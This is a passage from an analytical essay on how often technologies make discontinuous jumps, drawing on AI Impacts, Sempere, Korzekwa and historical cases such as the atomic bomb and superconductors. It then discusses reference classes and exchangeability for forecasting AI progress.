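The researchers wanted to learn how easily they could find large jumps and when these happen, so they chose trends that looked discontinuous. AI Impacts therefore describes its 32 percent figure as at best an upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary trend contains a large, robust jump somewhere in a stretch of its history.

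This kind of selection can have a large effect, though nobody knows how strong it was here. The sample contains 12 trends with a large robust jump and 26 without one. If trends with such a jump were ten times as likely to enter the sample, correcting for the selection would reduce the 12 to the equivalent of 1.2, and only about 4 percent of all trends would contain one. If they were three times as likely, the figure would be about 13 percent.

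Some errors would lead to an undercount, so even "upper bound" is a little too strong. The researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps at other times. They also passed over real jumps in fields with poor records because they required a clear earlier trend. Most of the jumps they found came after 1800, perhaps partly because better data survive from that period.

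### Letting someone else choose the technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also investigated jumps in ship size, tried to avoid this selection bias. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology, whose editors most likely didn't have jumps in mind when compiling it. The list included aviation, glass, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. Sempere read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity and how big it was.

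He concluded that 19 of the technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the definite or possible discontinuities as big, a rate of 24 percent across the 50 technologies. These included aviation, printing, radar, aluminium production and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA.

To compare his result with AI Impacts' figure, Sempere assumed that a thorough investigation would show about a third of the 12 to be large and robust. That leaves four in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounds to about 10 percent. He took the one-third from AI Impacts' finding that 32 percent of trends had such a jump, so his result is not an independent check on that figure. He suspected that the true figure was higher, because requiring robustness excludes jumps that probably happened but for which the data are poor. For instance, AI Impacts found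 no robust jump in the price of books after the invention of the printing press.

Sempere also estimated how many years passed before each technology's first big discontinuity, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. Excluding printing, which jumped in 1450, the waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88. That is roughly a 1 percent chance per year for a technology that jumps at some point. Since only about 10 percent of technologies do, the chance for a technology chosen at random is about 0.1 percent per year.

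This is the same as AI Impacts' average yearly rate, but the match depends heavily on the starting date Sempere chose for each technology. When he counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a jump was 1,055 years, and the rate among technologies that jump fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent a year. The rate for a randomly chosen technology would then be 0.01 percent a year. Sempere also recognised that a constant yearly chance is a simplification, because a new technology may need some minimum time before it can jump.

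His approach covers jumps that nobody measured, but it is often unclear what jumped. For petroleum, he pointed to the industry's take-off around 1850. The use of a fuel can rise sharply when people switch to it from another, even if their ability to heat a home or travel improves only gradually. For transistors, he pointed to the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible. It was slower and less reliable than its rival at first, and the number of computations a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after its invention in 1959. Some of his other cases, such as PCR, introduced an entirely new ability, which is similar to the kind of first step that AI Impacts excluded.

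Sempere acknowledged that his interest in discontinuities might have led him to see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's judgements. The list may also be biased, since editors are more likely to write a history of a technology that changed a lot.

### Broad categories and narrow ones

Rick Korzekwa, an AI Impacts researcher, compared the two samples. Eight of Sempere's 50 technologies were also among AI Impacts' cases. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as having a big discontinuity, and AI Impacts had found a large robust jump in three of those seven. This suggests that Sempere's assumption of one-third was, if anything, slightly low, though seven cases are too few to be sure.

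Korzekwa's main criticism was that many entries on the list are broad categories. Robotics, for instance, includes many more separate technologies than condoms do. Most broad categories may contain a jump even if jumps are very rare in any one technology. For example, if a category contained 20 technologies, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a big jump, it would have a 33 percent chance of containing at least one.

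In response, Sempere divided his list into 21 broad categories and 29 narrower ones. Big discontinuities appeared in 24 percent of each group, and medium ones in 29 percent of the broad categories and 10 percent of the narrow ones. He found no sign that breadth had inflated the number of big jumps, but the test was weak because there were only five big discontinuities in the broad group and seven in the narrow one. Sempere also decided for himself which categories were broad, and his narrow group included radio and the automobile, each of which covers many trends.

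Korzekwa's criticism therefore still holds for anyone estimating the chance of a jump in one particular measure. A forecaster estimating the chance of a jump anywhere in a large field should use a rate for broad categories. Korzekwa thought it plausible that AI belongs with the broad categories, but he noted that some jumps in AI would matter more than others. He would worry less about a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer than about one in predicting geopolitics.

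### Can someone always find a smooth metric?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern doubted that distinguishing continuous from discontinuous progress helps much in thinking about AI risk. Gwern argued that researchers with enough archives, hindsight and variables can make almost any development look continuous. Even the coronavirus pandemic was continuous in this sense, because the number of cases followed a smooth curve. A few specialists may watch a number climb for years, but that hardly helps if they do not know how important it will become.

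Gwern proposed asking whether a technology's effects were sudden for other large groups, especially for how they made decisions. By that test, European ships could count as a sudden change for the Aztecs or the rulers of Tokugawa Japan, even though the ships' performance may have improved gradually.

Sempere replied that he had not looked for smooth metrics. He counted radar as a discontinuity because it progressed so fast during the Second World War, even though it went through several versions, each a little better than the last. Radar also passed Gwern's test, since German submarines became much less effective after the Allies deployed it. If Sempere had explained away some jumps with hindsight, the true share of technologies with a big discontinuity would be higher than 24 percent. He conceded that part of the objection might apply to AI Impacts.

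Sempere is right that the bias Gwern described would make jumps look too rare. But hindsight can also make them look too common, because a researcher who tries enough metrics will eventually find one that jumps. The choice of curve also matters. British warships grew at an accelerating rate, and if researchers assume linear or exponential growth, the record for tonnage contains 11 jumps. Grace found that fitting a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date, removes all of them. It also shrinks the jump made by the civilian steamship *Great Eastern* from about 400 years to between 11 and 13.

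That hyperbola predicted ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, so it would have been a terrible guide to the following decade. AI Impacts reduces this problem by not searching for better-fitting curves, but its researchers still decided case by case whether to treat growth as linear or exponential and where each trend began.

Gwern's proposed test also measures surprise rather than discontinuity, and surprise depends on which trend people are watching. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, put the speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of its trend. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. A smooth trend can also surprise a government that ignores it until its effects arrive. The rate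 of jumps therefore indicates how often extrapolation fails, but not how often decision-makers are caught unprepared.

The choice of metric causes the same problem in AI. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that progress looks like a shallow straight line on Epoch AI's capabilities index but curves steeply upward on the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. Under AI Impacts' method, even that step would not count as a jump if it lay on the exponential trend of the earlier points.

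### Larger samples with fixed rules

Researchers can limit the effects of hindsight by choosing a metric and defining an advance beforehand, then applying both to a large dataset. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, did something close to this with about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1 percent of a year's products reached. They recorded an advance whenever the best level so far improved by more than about 26 percent from one year with usable data to the next.

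They found 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or about one in nine. This is far above AI Impacts' rates because their threshold for an advance is much lower and doesn't depend on the earlier trend. A capability that improved by 30 percent every year would count as an advance every year, though AI Impacts would find no jump. The sample also leaves out capabilities that barely changed, which raises the rate.

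Progress still came in bursts. In a smaller set of 29 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong selected by hand, 49 of the 63 episodes of rapid advance lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79 percent of the gain. Part of that concentration comes from the study's design, which required every period to start with a large improvement. But the bursts fit an earlier study that M'Hamdi and Jeong cite. Sood and Tellis (2005) examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance rose in steps, with little improvement in between.

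M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether market data could predict the next advance. They started with a model that used only the past performance of each capability, then added 20 indicators, including measures of competition between manufacturers and of the number and variety of products. The indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years they tested.

The same unevenness appears well beyond electronics. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analyzes 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. In every domain, long periods without a new record alternated with clusters of records. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take. The clustering fits Grace's observation that jumps often mark the start of faster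 progress. Because this pattern is normal, a plateau followed by a burst does not by itself show that something exceptional has happened. However, Yin and Wang counted records of any size and measured waiting times in attempts rather than years, so their data do not give a rate of ten-year or hundred-year jumps.

Farmer and Lafond dealt with hindsight most directly, by pretending not to know the future. They took the historical costs of 53 technologies, stood at a past date, forecast later costs from the earlier data alone, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift:

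log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

Each shock shifts all later costs, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. Once Farmer and Lafond adjusted for each technology's volatility and how far ahead they were forecasting, the errors for very different technologies followed much the same distribution. Some trends broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

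This is good evidence that costs usually follow their trends, and cost is closer to what buyers care about than the height of a building or the range of a gun. It is weaker evidence about very rare jumps. Many of the cost records have only 15 or 20 data points, so all 53 together might cover about a thousand years of technological history. At AI Impacts' rate of 0.1 percent a year, that sample would contain about one large robust jump, so finding none would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 0.1 percent or far lower.

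## Why were a few discoveries useful at once?

The atomic bomb broke far away from its trend and went straight into use, which is a rare combination. High-temperature superconductors also broke away from their trend, but most of the uses people hoped for took decades. People quickly found a use for the laser even though its first version was weak. Serious development of penicillin began about ten years after its discovery.

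### The atomic bomb

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. On this scale, according to Grace, explosives improved from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, rated around 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend. The figure depends on how one draws that trend, but every alternative AI Impacts tried gave more than 3,000 years. Korzekwa (2022) reports in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that conventional explosives had improved by only 20 percent in the century before the bomb. At that pace, going from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 4,200 years.

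The early bombs did not clearly make explosive power any cheaper. AI Impacts made these rough estimates, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, average including the whole project | $111,000 |

The comparison overstates the atomic bomb's relative cost, because the figures for ammonium nitrate and TNT cover only the explosive. Later nuclear weapons may also have been far cheaper. AI Impacts estimated a cost of about $400 per ton from a 2013 American plan to build 3,000 of them, though it calls this figure very approximate.

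The military wanted the atomic bomb because it was so powerful for its weight that a single aircraft could deliver the equivalent of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The United States was already at war and had the bombers and crews, so it used the weapon within a month of the first test. The lag before first use was almost seven years if we count from late 1938, when physicists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. That is still short compared with the median of 24 years for successful medical treatments.

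Grace lists four features of the atomic bomb that might explain the jump. It used a new physical phenomenon. The Manhattan Project, which built it, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time scientists realised such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, so there was no long period of small early attempts. And a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass, the minimum amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction.

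To explain the size of the jump, AI Impacts points to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, estimates that nuclear reactions typically hold about a hundred thousand times as much energy per unit of mass as chemical ones. No materials fall within the three orders of magnitude between the most energetic chemical materials and the least energetic nuclear ones, so designers could not close the gap gradually. AI Impacts doubts that the critical mass, though a threshold, directly explains the size of the jump, but it may have contributed by ruling out a small, cheap bomb as a first step.

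### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor works only below a certain temperature. By 1986 the record had crept up to nearly 30 kelvin (K), or 30 degrees above absolute zero, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out anything much higher. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller announced a ceramic that worked at about 35 K. In 1987 a related ceramic, YBCO, reached 93 K. The trend before 1986 had been 0.41 K a year, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the size of the jump as:

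(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

YBCO was the first superconductor to work above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, so it needed much less refrigeration than earlier ones. *Time* magazine put the discovery of high-temperature superconductors on its cover in May 1987 and imagined a few cables supplying a whole city with electricity. *High-Temperature Cuprate Superconductors Get to Work* (Malozemoff, Mannhart and Scalapino, 2005) reviewed their uses 18 years later. American mobile-phone base stations were using about 4,000 filters made from them. Cables had passed trials in several countries, and engineers expected to connect the first permanent one to a power grid in 2006. The first commercial order for power equipment was for five machines to stabilise the grid in Tennessee, and it depended on the success of a prototype.

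The main obstacle was turning a brittle ceramic into wire. The current the material can carry falls exponentially as neighbouring crystals become more misaligned. According to *Perspectives in power applications of low and mainly high temperature superconductors* (García-Tabarés, Toral and colleagues, 2025), the fall begins at about four degrees of misalignment in YBCO and its close relatives, and manufacturers need tapes up to a kilometre long. Scientific American's *The “Woodstock of Physics” Is Finally Living Up to Its Promise* says researchers needed a couple of decades just to work out how to make the tape.

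The record temperature was also a poor guide to usefulness. A useful superconductor must also carry a large current and tolerate a strong magnetic field, and a material that superconducts at a high temperature can do badly at both. García-Tabarés and colleagues compare the YBCO family with a bismuth compound that superconducts up to 108 K, at least 13 degrees higher. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the bismuth compound can no longer carry current without loss once the field reaches a certain strength below one tesla, while the best of the YBCO family can withstand nearly 13 tesla.

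Almost forty years after high-temperature superconductors were discovered, García-Tabarés and colleagues describe them as "starting to become mature". Scientists use them in some of the strongest research magnets. *High Field Magnet Programme* (2025), a European plan for accelerator magnets, reports fields of 32 tesla in magnets for general research and 28.2 tesla in instruments that analyse molecules. Older superconducting wires can reach only about 20 tesla.

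Much of the new demand comes from companies trying to generate power by nuclear fusion. *Business models to assure availability of advanced superconductors for the accelerator sector* (Cooley, Amm and colleagues, 2023) found that about $2 billion of private fusion money was pushing manufacturers to increase production tenfold, although the material still cost at least five times as much as the best older wire. *China completes world's largest fusion magnet, clearing key hurdle for 'artificial sun'* (Li and Tao, 2026) reported in July that a high-temperature superconducting coil for a Chinese fusion device had passed its full tests. In August, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) explained why the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected its own machine to produce net energy, which it had not yet done. Superconducting power equipment for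 data centres is at a similar stage. *VEIR raises $110 million for superconducting data-center power systems* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that VEIR is still preparing its commercial deployments.

A jump may often mark the start of faster progress, as Grace observed, but the burst of progress in the superconducting temperature record also ended within a decade. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that the record for superconductivity without extreme pressure, about 133 K, stood for more than 30 years.

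### First versions are usually poor

Korzekwa's claim that first versions are almost always poor holds even for some large jumps. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, made sending a short message much faster. News from New York had taken more than a week to reach London by ship. But the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks.

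A discovery can become useful quickly even if its first version is poor. The first laser, which Theodore Maiman built in 1960, did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. The highest intensity of artificial light had been doubling about every ten years, but after 1960 it doubled every six months for over 15 years, a billionfold increase. That helps explain how surgeons could use a laser on an eye within 18 months of the first laser. Laser rangefinders followed a few years later.

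Penicillin took longer to become useful. Its discoverer, Alexander Fleming, insisted it was suitable only for surface infections, and researchers disagreed about how stable and effective it was. Korzekwa attributes most of a ten-year delay in its development to this confusion. The delay ended when Howard Florey and Ernst Chain pursued it as an injected drug. For syphilis, Grace tentatively concludes that penicillin was not much more effective than the previous drug if patients finished the treatment. Its main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant, so more patients probably finished it.

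Korzekwa's explanation is that designers can improve only a few things at a time, often at the expense of others. To fly a First World War bomber across the Atlantic, they had to increase its range, most easily by giving up useful features such as the ability to carry bombs. It is also easier to build something that works at all if it doesn't have to be practical. Maiman beat competitors whose designs had more obvious practical value but were harder to get right. Inventors can then learn from the crude version how to make a better one.

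The atomic bomb is the clearest exception Korzekwa knows of. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly and in secret, with extremely scarce material, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa thinks that with plentiful material and no deadline, they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon.

Physics may also help explain why the first atomic bomb was useful. A device with less than a critical mass does not explode, and one with enough material releases far more energy than any conventional bomb. But a test device could still have been useless if it was too big for an aircraft to carry. The laser also had enormous potential, yet its first version was not useful, because Maiman could build a weak one cheaply and let others improve it. Korzekwa's explanation and the physical one are compatible,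 and a single case can't show how much each contributed.

The generalisation also depends on what counts as the first version. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was useful from the start, though only for jobs such as pumping water out of mines. Thomas Savery had built a much less practical steam pump more than a decade earlier. If historians count Savery's pump as the first version, then the first version was poor rather than a commercial success like Newcomen's.

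### Speed records and the width of the ocean

Some records jumped because a new kind of vehicle became able to compete for them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* tracks how fast a weapon could have crossed the Atlantic. Until 1957 the fastest way was in a vehicle with people on board, so the passenger record was the same. From 1841 to 1957 the group found five jumps of at least ten years:

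| Year | Vehicle | Speed in knots | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | *Oregon*, a steamship | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Converted bomber, first non-stop flight | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor, an airliner | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation, an airliner | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7, an intercontinental missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |

The two large jumps came when aircraft replaced ships and when missiles replaced aircraft. Better versions of the same kind of vehicle never gained more than 25 years of progress at once.

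The jump in 1919 was a threshold effect. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aircraft kept getting faster for 16 years before one had the range to fly non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland. Stopping on the way did not help much, since the first crossing by air, a few weeks before the non-stop flight, took more than ten days.

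A careful observer before the First World War could have predicted this. Aircraft were gaining speed faster than ships, so the first one with enough range to cross the Atlantic would break the record easily, and the later it arrived, the larger the margin would be. The range of aircraft was also rising quickly, from several hundred feet in 1903 to 1,600 miles in 1919, doubling about every 14 months on average. At least some people expected a crossing, since the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for one and suspended it during the war.

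The missile was even more predictable, because it coasts like a thrown ball and physics therefore fixed its minimum speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, obeys two equations:

range = launch speed² ÷ *g*

speed over the ground = launch speed ÷ √2

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a range of 1,600 miles, the launch speed is about 9,800 knots and the speed over the ground is about 6,900, close to Grace's figure of 7,000. AI Impacts calculates that the jump would have been less than a hundred years of progress only if the missile had travelled at less than 2,314 knots over the ground. At that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. Any ballistic missile that crossed the Atlantic in the 1950s would therefore have broken the record by more than a hundred years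 of progress.

The equations gave the size of the jump, but its date depended on progress in rockets. There would have been no jump if aircraft had reached similar speeds first. To predict the date, an observer had to notice that rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and then work out when rockets would have enough range. This is easier in hindsight, because we know which new technology to watch.

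Jumps may also be more common in measures that few people are trying to improve. AI Impacts sees weak evidence for this in the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner across the Atlantic. Shipping lines competed for it, and their records rose in small steps.

### What physics could predict

The missile example suggests a broader objection to forecasting from trends. In 1939, the history of explosives offered little evidence about how important a nuclear weapon would be. Measurements of the mass of uranium and of the lighter atoms it splits into were far more informative, because the difference in mass shows how much energy fission releases. On this view, forecasters should study what the laws of nature allow instead of extrapolating from past performance.

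The objection is convincing about the bomb's potential, but less so about what the first bomb would achieve. Korzekwa reports that by 1960 some weapons released a thousand times as much energy per unit of mass as the first bomb, so the first bomb was nowhere near the physical limit. The Manhattan Project scientists knew the relevant physics better than anyone, but their predictions of its power still varied widely, and some expected it to fail completely.

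Physical theory can also mislead. It led physicists to expect a ceiling of about 30 K for superconductivity, but the record passed three times that figure within a year of the first ceramic superconductor. Physical limits are also little help in predicting dates. Physicists have known for decades that fusion fuel holds an enormous amount of energy, yet by August 2026, according to Shankland, only one machine had achieved net fusion energy. The best forecast of the missile would have used physics to estimate the size of the jump and the trend in rocketry to estimate the date.

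### What went with immediate use

The inventions that people used soonest improved something their users badly needed. Bombers could carry only so much weight, and the atomic bomb multiplied the destruction each ton could cause. Superconductors that worked at higher temperatures were easier to cool, but engineers also needed a flexible wire that could carry a large current in a strong magnetic field.

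It also helped if users already had everything else they needed. Telegraph lines already ran overland at both ends of the second transatlantic cable, which carried messages less than a day after the ship laying it reached port in 1866. Superconductors, by contrast, needed new factories, new magnets and sometimes a new kind of power station.

Finally, someone had to solve the practical problems before a discovery could be used. The Manhattan Project solved them before its first test, at great expense. Laser researchers solved them after the first laser worked, but trials were cheap and progress was fast. A large jump was neither necessary nor sufficient for a discovery to be useful at once. Surgeons adopted the laser although AI Impacts found no robust jump in the brightness of light, while the superconductor YBCO was a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate but had little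 practical use until it could be made into tape.

These cases can suggest causes, but they can't show how often an invention with the same features succeeds. Most of them come from AI Impacts' sample, which favoured sudden progress. Korzekwa also left out technologies that have so far been useful only in research. A fair count would have to include the failures. Stroke treatments, for instance, had desperate patients, trained doctors and equipped hospitals ready to use them. But only 1 percent of the therapies for circulatory diseases, including stroke, that Ineichen and colleagues followed won approval.

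## When is a rate from one field evidence about another?

A new stroke drug belongs to several groups of past cases, and its estimated odds of approval depend on which group a forecaster uses. In the animal studies that Ineichen and colleagues followed, 5 percent of all therapies won approval, but only 1 percent of those for circulatory diseases, which include stroke, did. If a forecaster looked only at pills, or only at drugs from large companies, the odds would probably change again.

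Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century with the case of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. To estimate the chance that Smith will live to 61, we could use the death rate of fifty-year-olds, of Englishmen or of people with tuberculosis, and these rates differ.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as long-run frequency, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics to estimate the probability of a single case. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the new case, but it also leaves fewer of them, so the statistics become less reliable. There may also be no single narrowest class with reliable statistics. For example, we may know the death rates of fifty-year-old Englishmen and of tuberculosis patients in warm countries, but we can't calculate the death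 rate of people who belong to both groups from those two rates alone.

In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem arises not only for people who define probability as frequency but also for the other main accounts of probability, at least if they are to guide anyone's expectations. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on that argument, pointing out that calling a probability a degree of belief does not help, because we must still decide which facts about the world should constrain the belief.

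The rate of jumps depends on what one counts. Large robust jumps occurred in 32 percent of AI Impacts' trends, 43 percent of its areas of technology and, by Sempere's estimate, about 8 percent of the technologies on his list. AI is a technology and an area of technology, and it has many performance trends, so a forecaster could defend using any of these figures.

People who make many predictions can use statistics to help choose a reference class. An insurer with a million customers can try different ways of grouping them and keep the one that produces the smallest errors. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once reduces the problem of choosing a class in this way, but that purely statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case. The development of human-level AI is an individual case, so forecasters need some other reason to prefer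 one class to another.

### Exchangeability

When a forecaster applies an old rate to a new case, they assume *exchangeability*: before looking at the outcomes, they know nothing that would make them expect different results from one case than from another. In mathematical terms, their probability for a pattern of results does not depend on which case has which result. For three technologies, of which exactly one jumps, this means:

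P(jump, no jump, no jump) = P(no jump, jump, no jump) = P(no jump, no jump, jump)

Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, described inference as reasoning from known cases to a new one, and argued that exchangeability can connect them. They relied on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If the past cases are numerous and the new case is exchangeable with them, the probability of an event in the new case is the proportion of past cases in which it happened.

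Lindley and Novick note that cases can be exchangeable in one quantity but not in another. For example, a forecaster might have no reason to expect a new algorithm to jump further above its trend than a new alloy, but good reason to expect people to use the algorithm sooner, because nobody has to build a foundry first. The forecaster could then apply the rate of jumps in metallurgy to the algorithm, but not the rate at which new alloys quickly came into use.

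Exchangeability can also hold within subgroups but not across them, and combining the subgroups can then reverse a conclusion. In an example from Lindley and Novick, 50 percent of 40 treated patients recover, compared with 40 percent of 40 untreated ones. But among both the men and the women, the recovery rate is ten percentage points higher for untreated patients, so a new patient would be better off untreated. The treatment looked good overall because the doctor gave it mostly to men, who recover more often with or without it.

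Lindley and Novick then apply the same numbers to a different example. The treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and sex becomes height. The white variety yields more overall, but less among both tall and short plants. A farmer should follow the overall figure and plant the white variety. The natural explanation is that the variety affects how tall the plants grow, whereas a treatment does not affect a patient's sex. The same numbers therefore support opposite advice, depending on how the variables affect each other.

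In *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, Gelman (2022) argues that schools can differ a great deal and still be exchangeable to someone who does not know which ones are better. If that person has the schools' earlier results, they can include them in the model. Gelman was replying to the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who objected in 1972 to treating schools as exchangeable because records showed that they differ widely. Critics of base rates sometimes make a similar objection, that AI can't be exchangeable with steamships because the two are so different.

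One reader of Gelman's post treated all the randomised trials in a large medical database as exchangeable, and called this a choice about which information to use. If we know only that a trial comes from the database, we should compare it with every trial there, but once we learn that it is a phase 2 trial, an intermediate stage of testing, we should compare it with the other phase 2 trials. A forecaster who uses the rate for all technologies is likewise choosing to ignore everything else they know about AI. That can give a sensible starting estimate, but it doesn't justify leaving that knowledge out of the final one.

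Another reader pointed out that a forecaster who assumes exchangeability must ignore the order of events. Suppose that 12 of 24 trials succeed. The forecast for the next trial must be the same whether the successes were scattered or came in one unbroken run that ended nine trials ago. This is a poor assumption for records of technology, because most of the jumps that AI Impacts found came after 1800, and Grace noticed that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Years in the twelfth and twentieth centuries are therefore not exchangeable, and a rate averaged over both centuries is a poor guide to either.

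Having no evidence that cases differ is also different from having evidence that they are alike. *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry* argues that exchangeability is a weak assumption when it means only that the evidence is the same for each case. But anyone who combines it with the standard theory of rational choice must act as if completely confident that the cases are identical, which is hard to justify when evidence is sparse. A forecaster may see no relevant difference between AI and other technologies only because they know little about either.

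### Facts that justify an inference

Whether a difference between two cases matters depends on the subject. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form. One infers that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, and the other infers that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The bismuth inference is so reliable that chemistry textbooks give melting points measured on a few samples. The wax inference is weak because "wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

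Both arguments go from "some" to "all", so their form can't explain the difference. Norton explains it by a fact about chemistry, that samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. There are exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several solid forms with different melting points. He concludes that every inductive inference depends on facts about its subject, or in his words, "All induction is local". He also rejects a general rule that we may generalise only within uniform classes. He argues that we can define a uniform class only as one in which generalising works, unless we mention particular facts about bismuth and wax.

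On Norton's view, a low rate of jumps in old technologies is relevant to AI only if some fact about technology explains why jumps are rare and also applies to AI. One candidate is Shah and colleagues' point that overall performance usually depends on many partly independent subproblems. If that also holds for AI, the old rate is informative. The 5 percent licensing rate in medicine is partly due to other facts, such as that treatments that work in mice may not work in people. Those facts are not evidence about whether a better way of compressing video will soon be useful.

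A forecaster can then investigate the supposed cause of a rate directly, but doing so does not settle every dispute. In *The Facts of the Matter* (2005), a reply to Norton, the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the main controversies about induction concern the proper standards and aims of inference rather than facts about the subject. For instance, two people could agree on everything known about AI and still disagree about how much evidence a forecaster needs before departing from a base rate.

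### Adjusting for known differences

A finding from one field can still be useful in another if we understand the effects of the differences between them. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers may apply an experimental result from one population to another, which they call *transportability*. They complain that the literature mostly lists threats, or ways such an inference could go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions that would make it valid. They suspect that this is partly because citing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

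In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the effect of the same treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can reweight the results:

effect in New York = sum over all ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

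The same approach applies to base rates. Suppose that in an old field, discoveries have a 2 percent chance of quick use if they need a regulator's approval and a 20 percent chance if they don't. If 90 percent of the old field's discoveries need approval, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent. If only 10 percent need approval in a new field, applying the same two rates gives an expected overall rate of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.2 percent. The old field's rates can therefore inform a forecast about the new one even though the overall rates differ almost fivefold.

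The adjustment works only if the factor that differs is a cause of the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with skill in a language. Skill has no effect on how the treatment works, but it varies with age, which the researchers have not measured. The Los Angeles result needs adjusting if New Yorkers differ in skill from Angelenos because they are older, but not if the two groups are equally old and New Yorkers learn languages earlier. The data on skill, treatment and outcome could be the same in both situations, so nobody can tell from the data alone which calculation is right.

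Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her colleagues found that clinical testing came about eight times as fast when a paper had an industry author. Companies also do much AI research, and if companies speed up the work, a forecaster could reasonably multiply AI's chance of quick use by a similar factor. But if drug companies mostly join projects that are already close to a product, industry authorship is a sign of that closeness in medicine. It may not be in AI, where companies may also pay for more speculative research.

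Pearl and Bareinboim compare two populations by drawing a diagram of causes and marking each mechanism that may differ. They assume that unmarked mechanisms are the same in both. If someone marks every mechanism, the first population provides no information about the second. Saying only that "AI is different" doesn't identify which mechanisms to mark. A critic who raises this objection has to say which cause of delay or of smooth progress is absent in AI, and a forecaster who relies on the rate from another field has to say which causes they think are the same.

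The theory was developed for treatment effects in experiments, whereas base rates are frequencies observed outside experiments. Forecasters can therefore use it to organise their assumptions, but they can't confidently apply it as a formula.

### How much weight to give other fields

Forecasters often have a few observations from the field they care about and many from others. They could use only the few or lump everything together. Statisticians usually prefer *partial pooling*, which combines the two:

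estimate = *w* × own record + (1 − *w*) × average of other fields

*w* = *n* ÷ (*n* + σ²/τ²)

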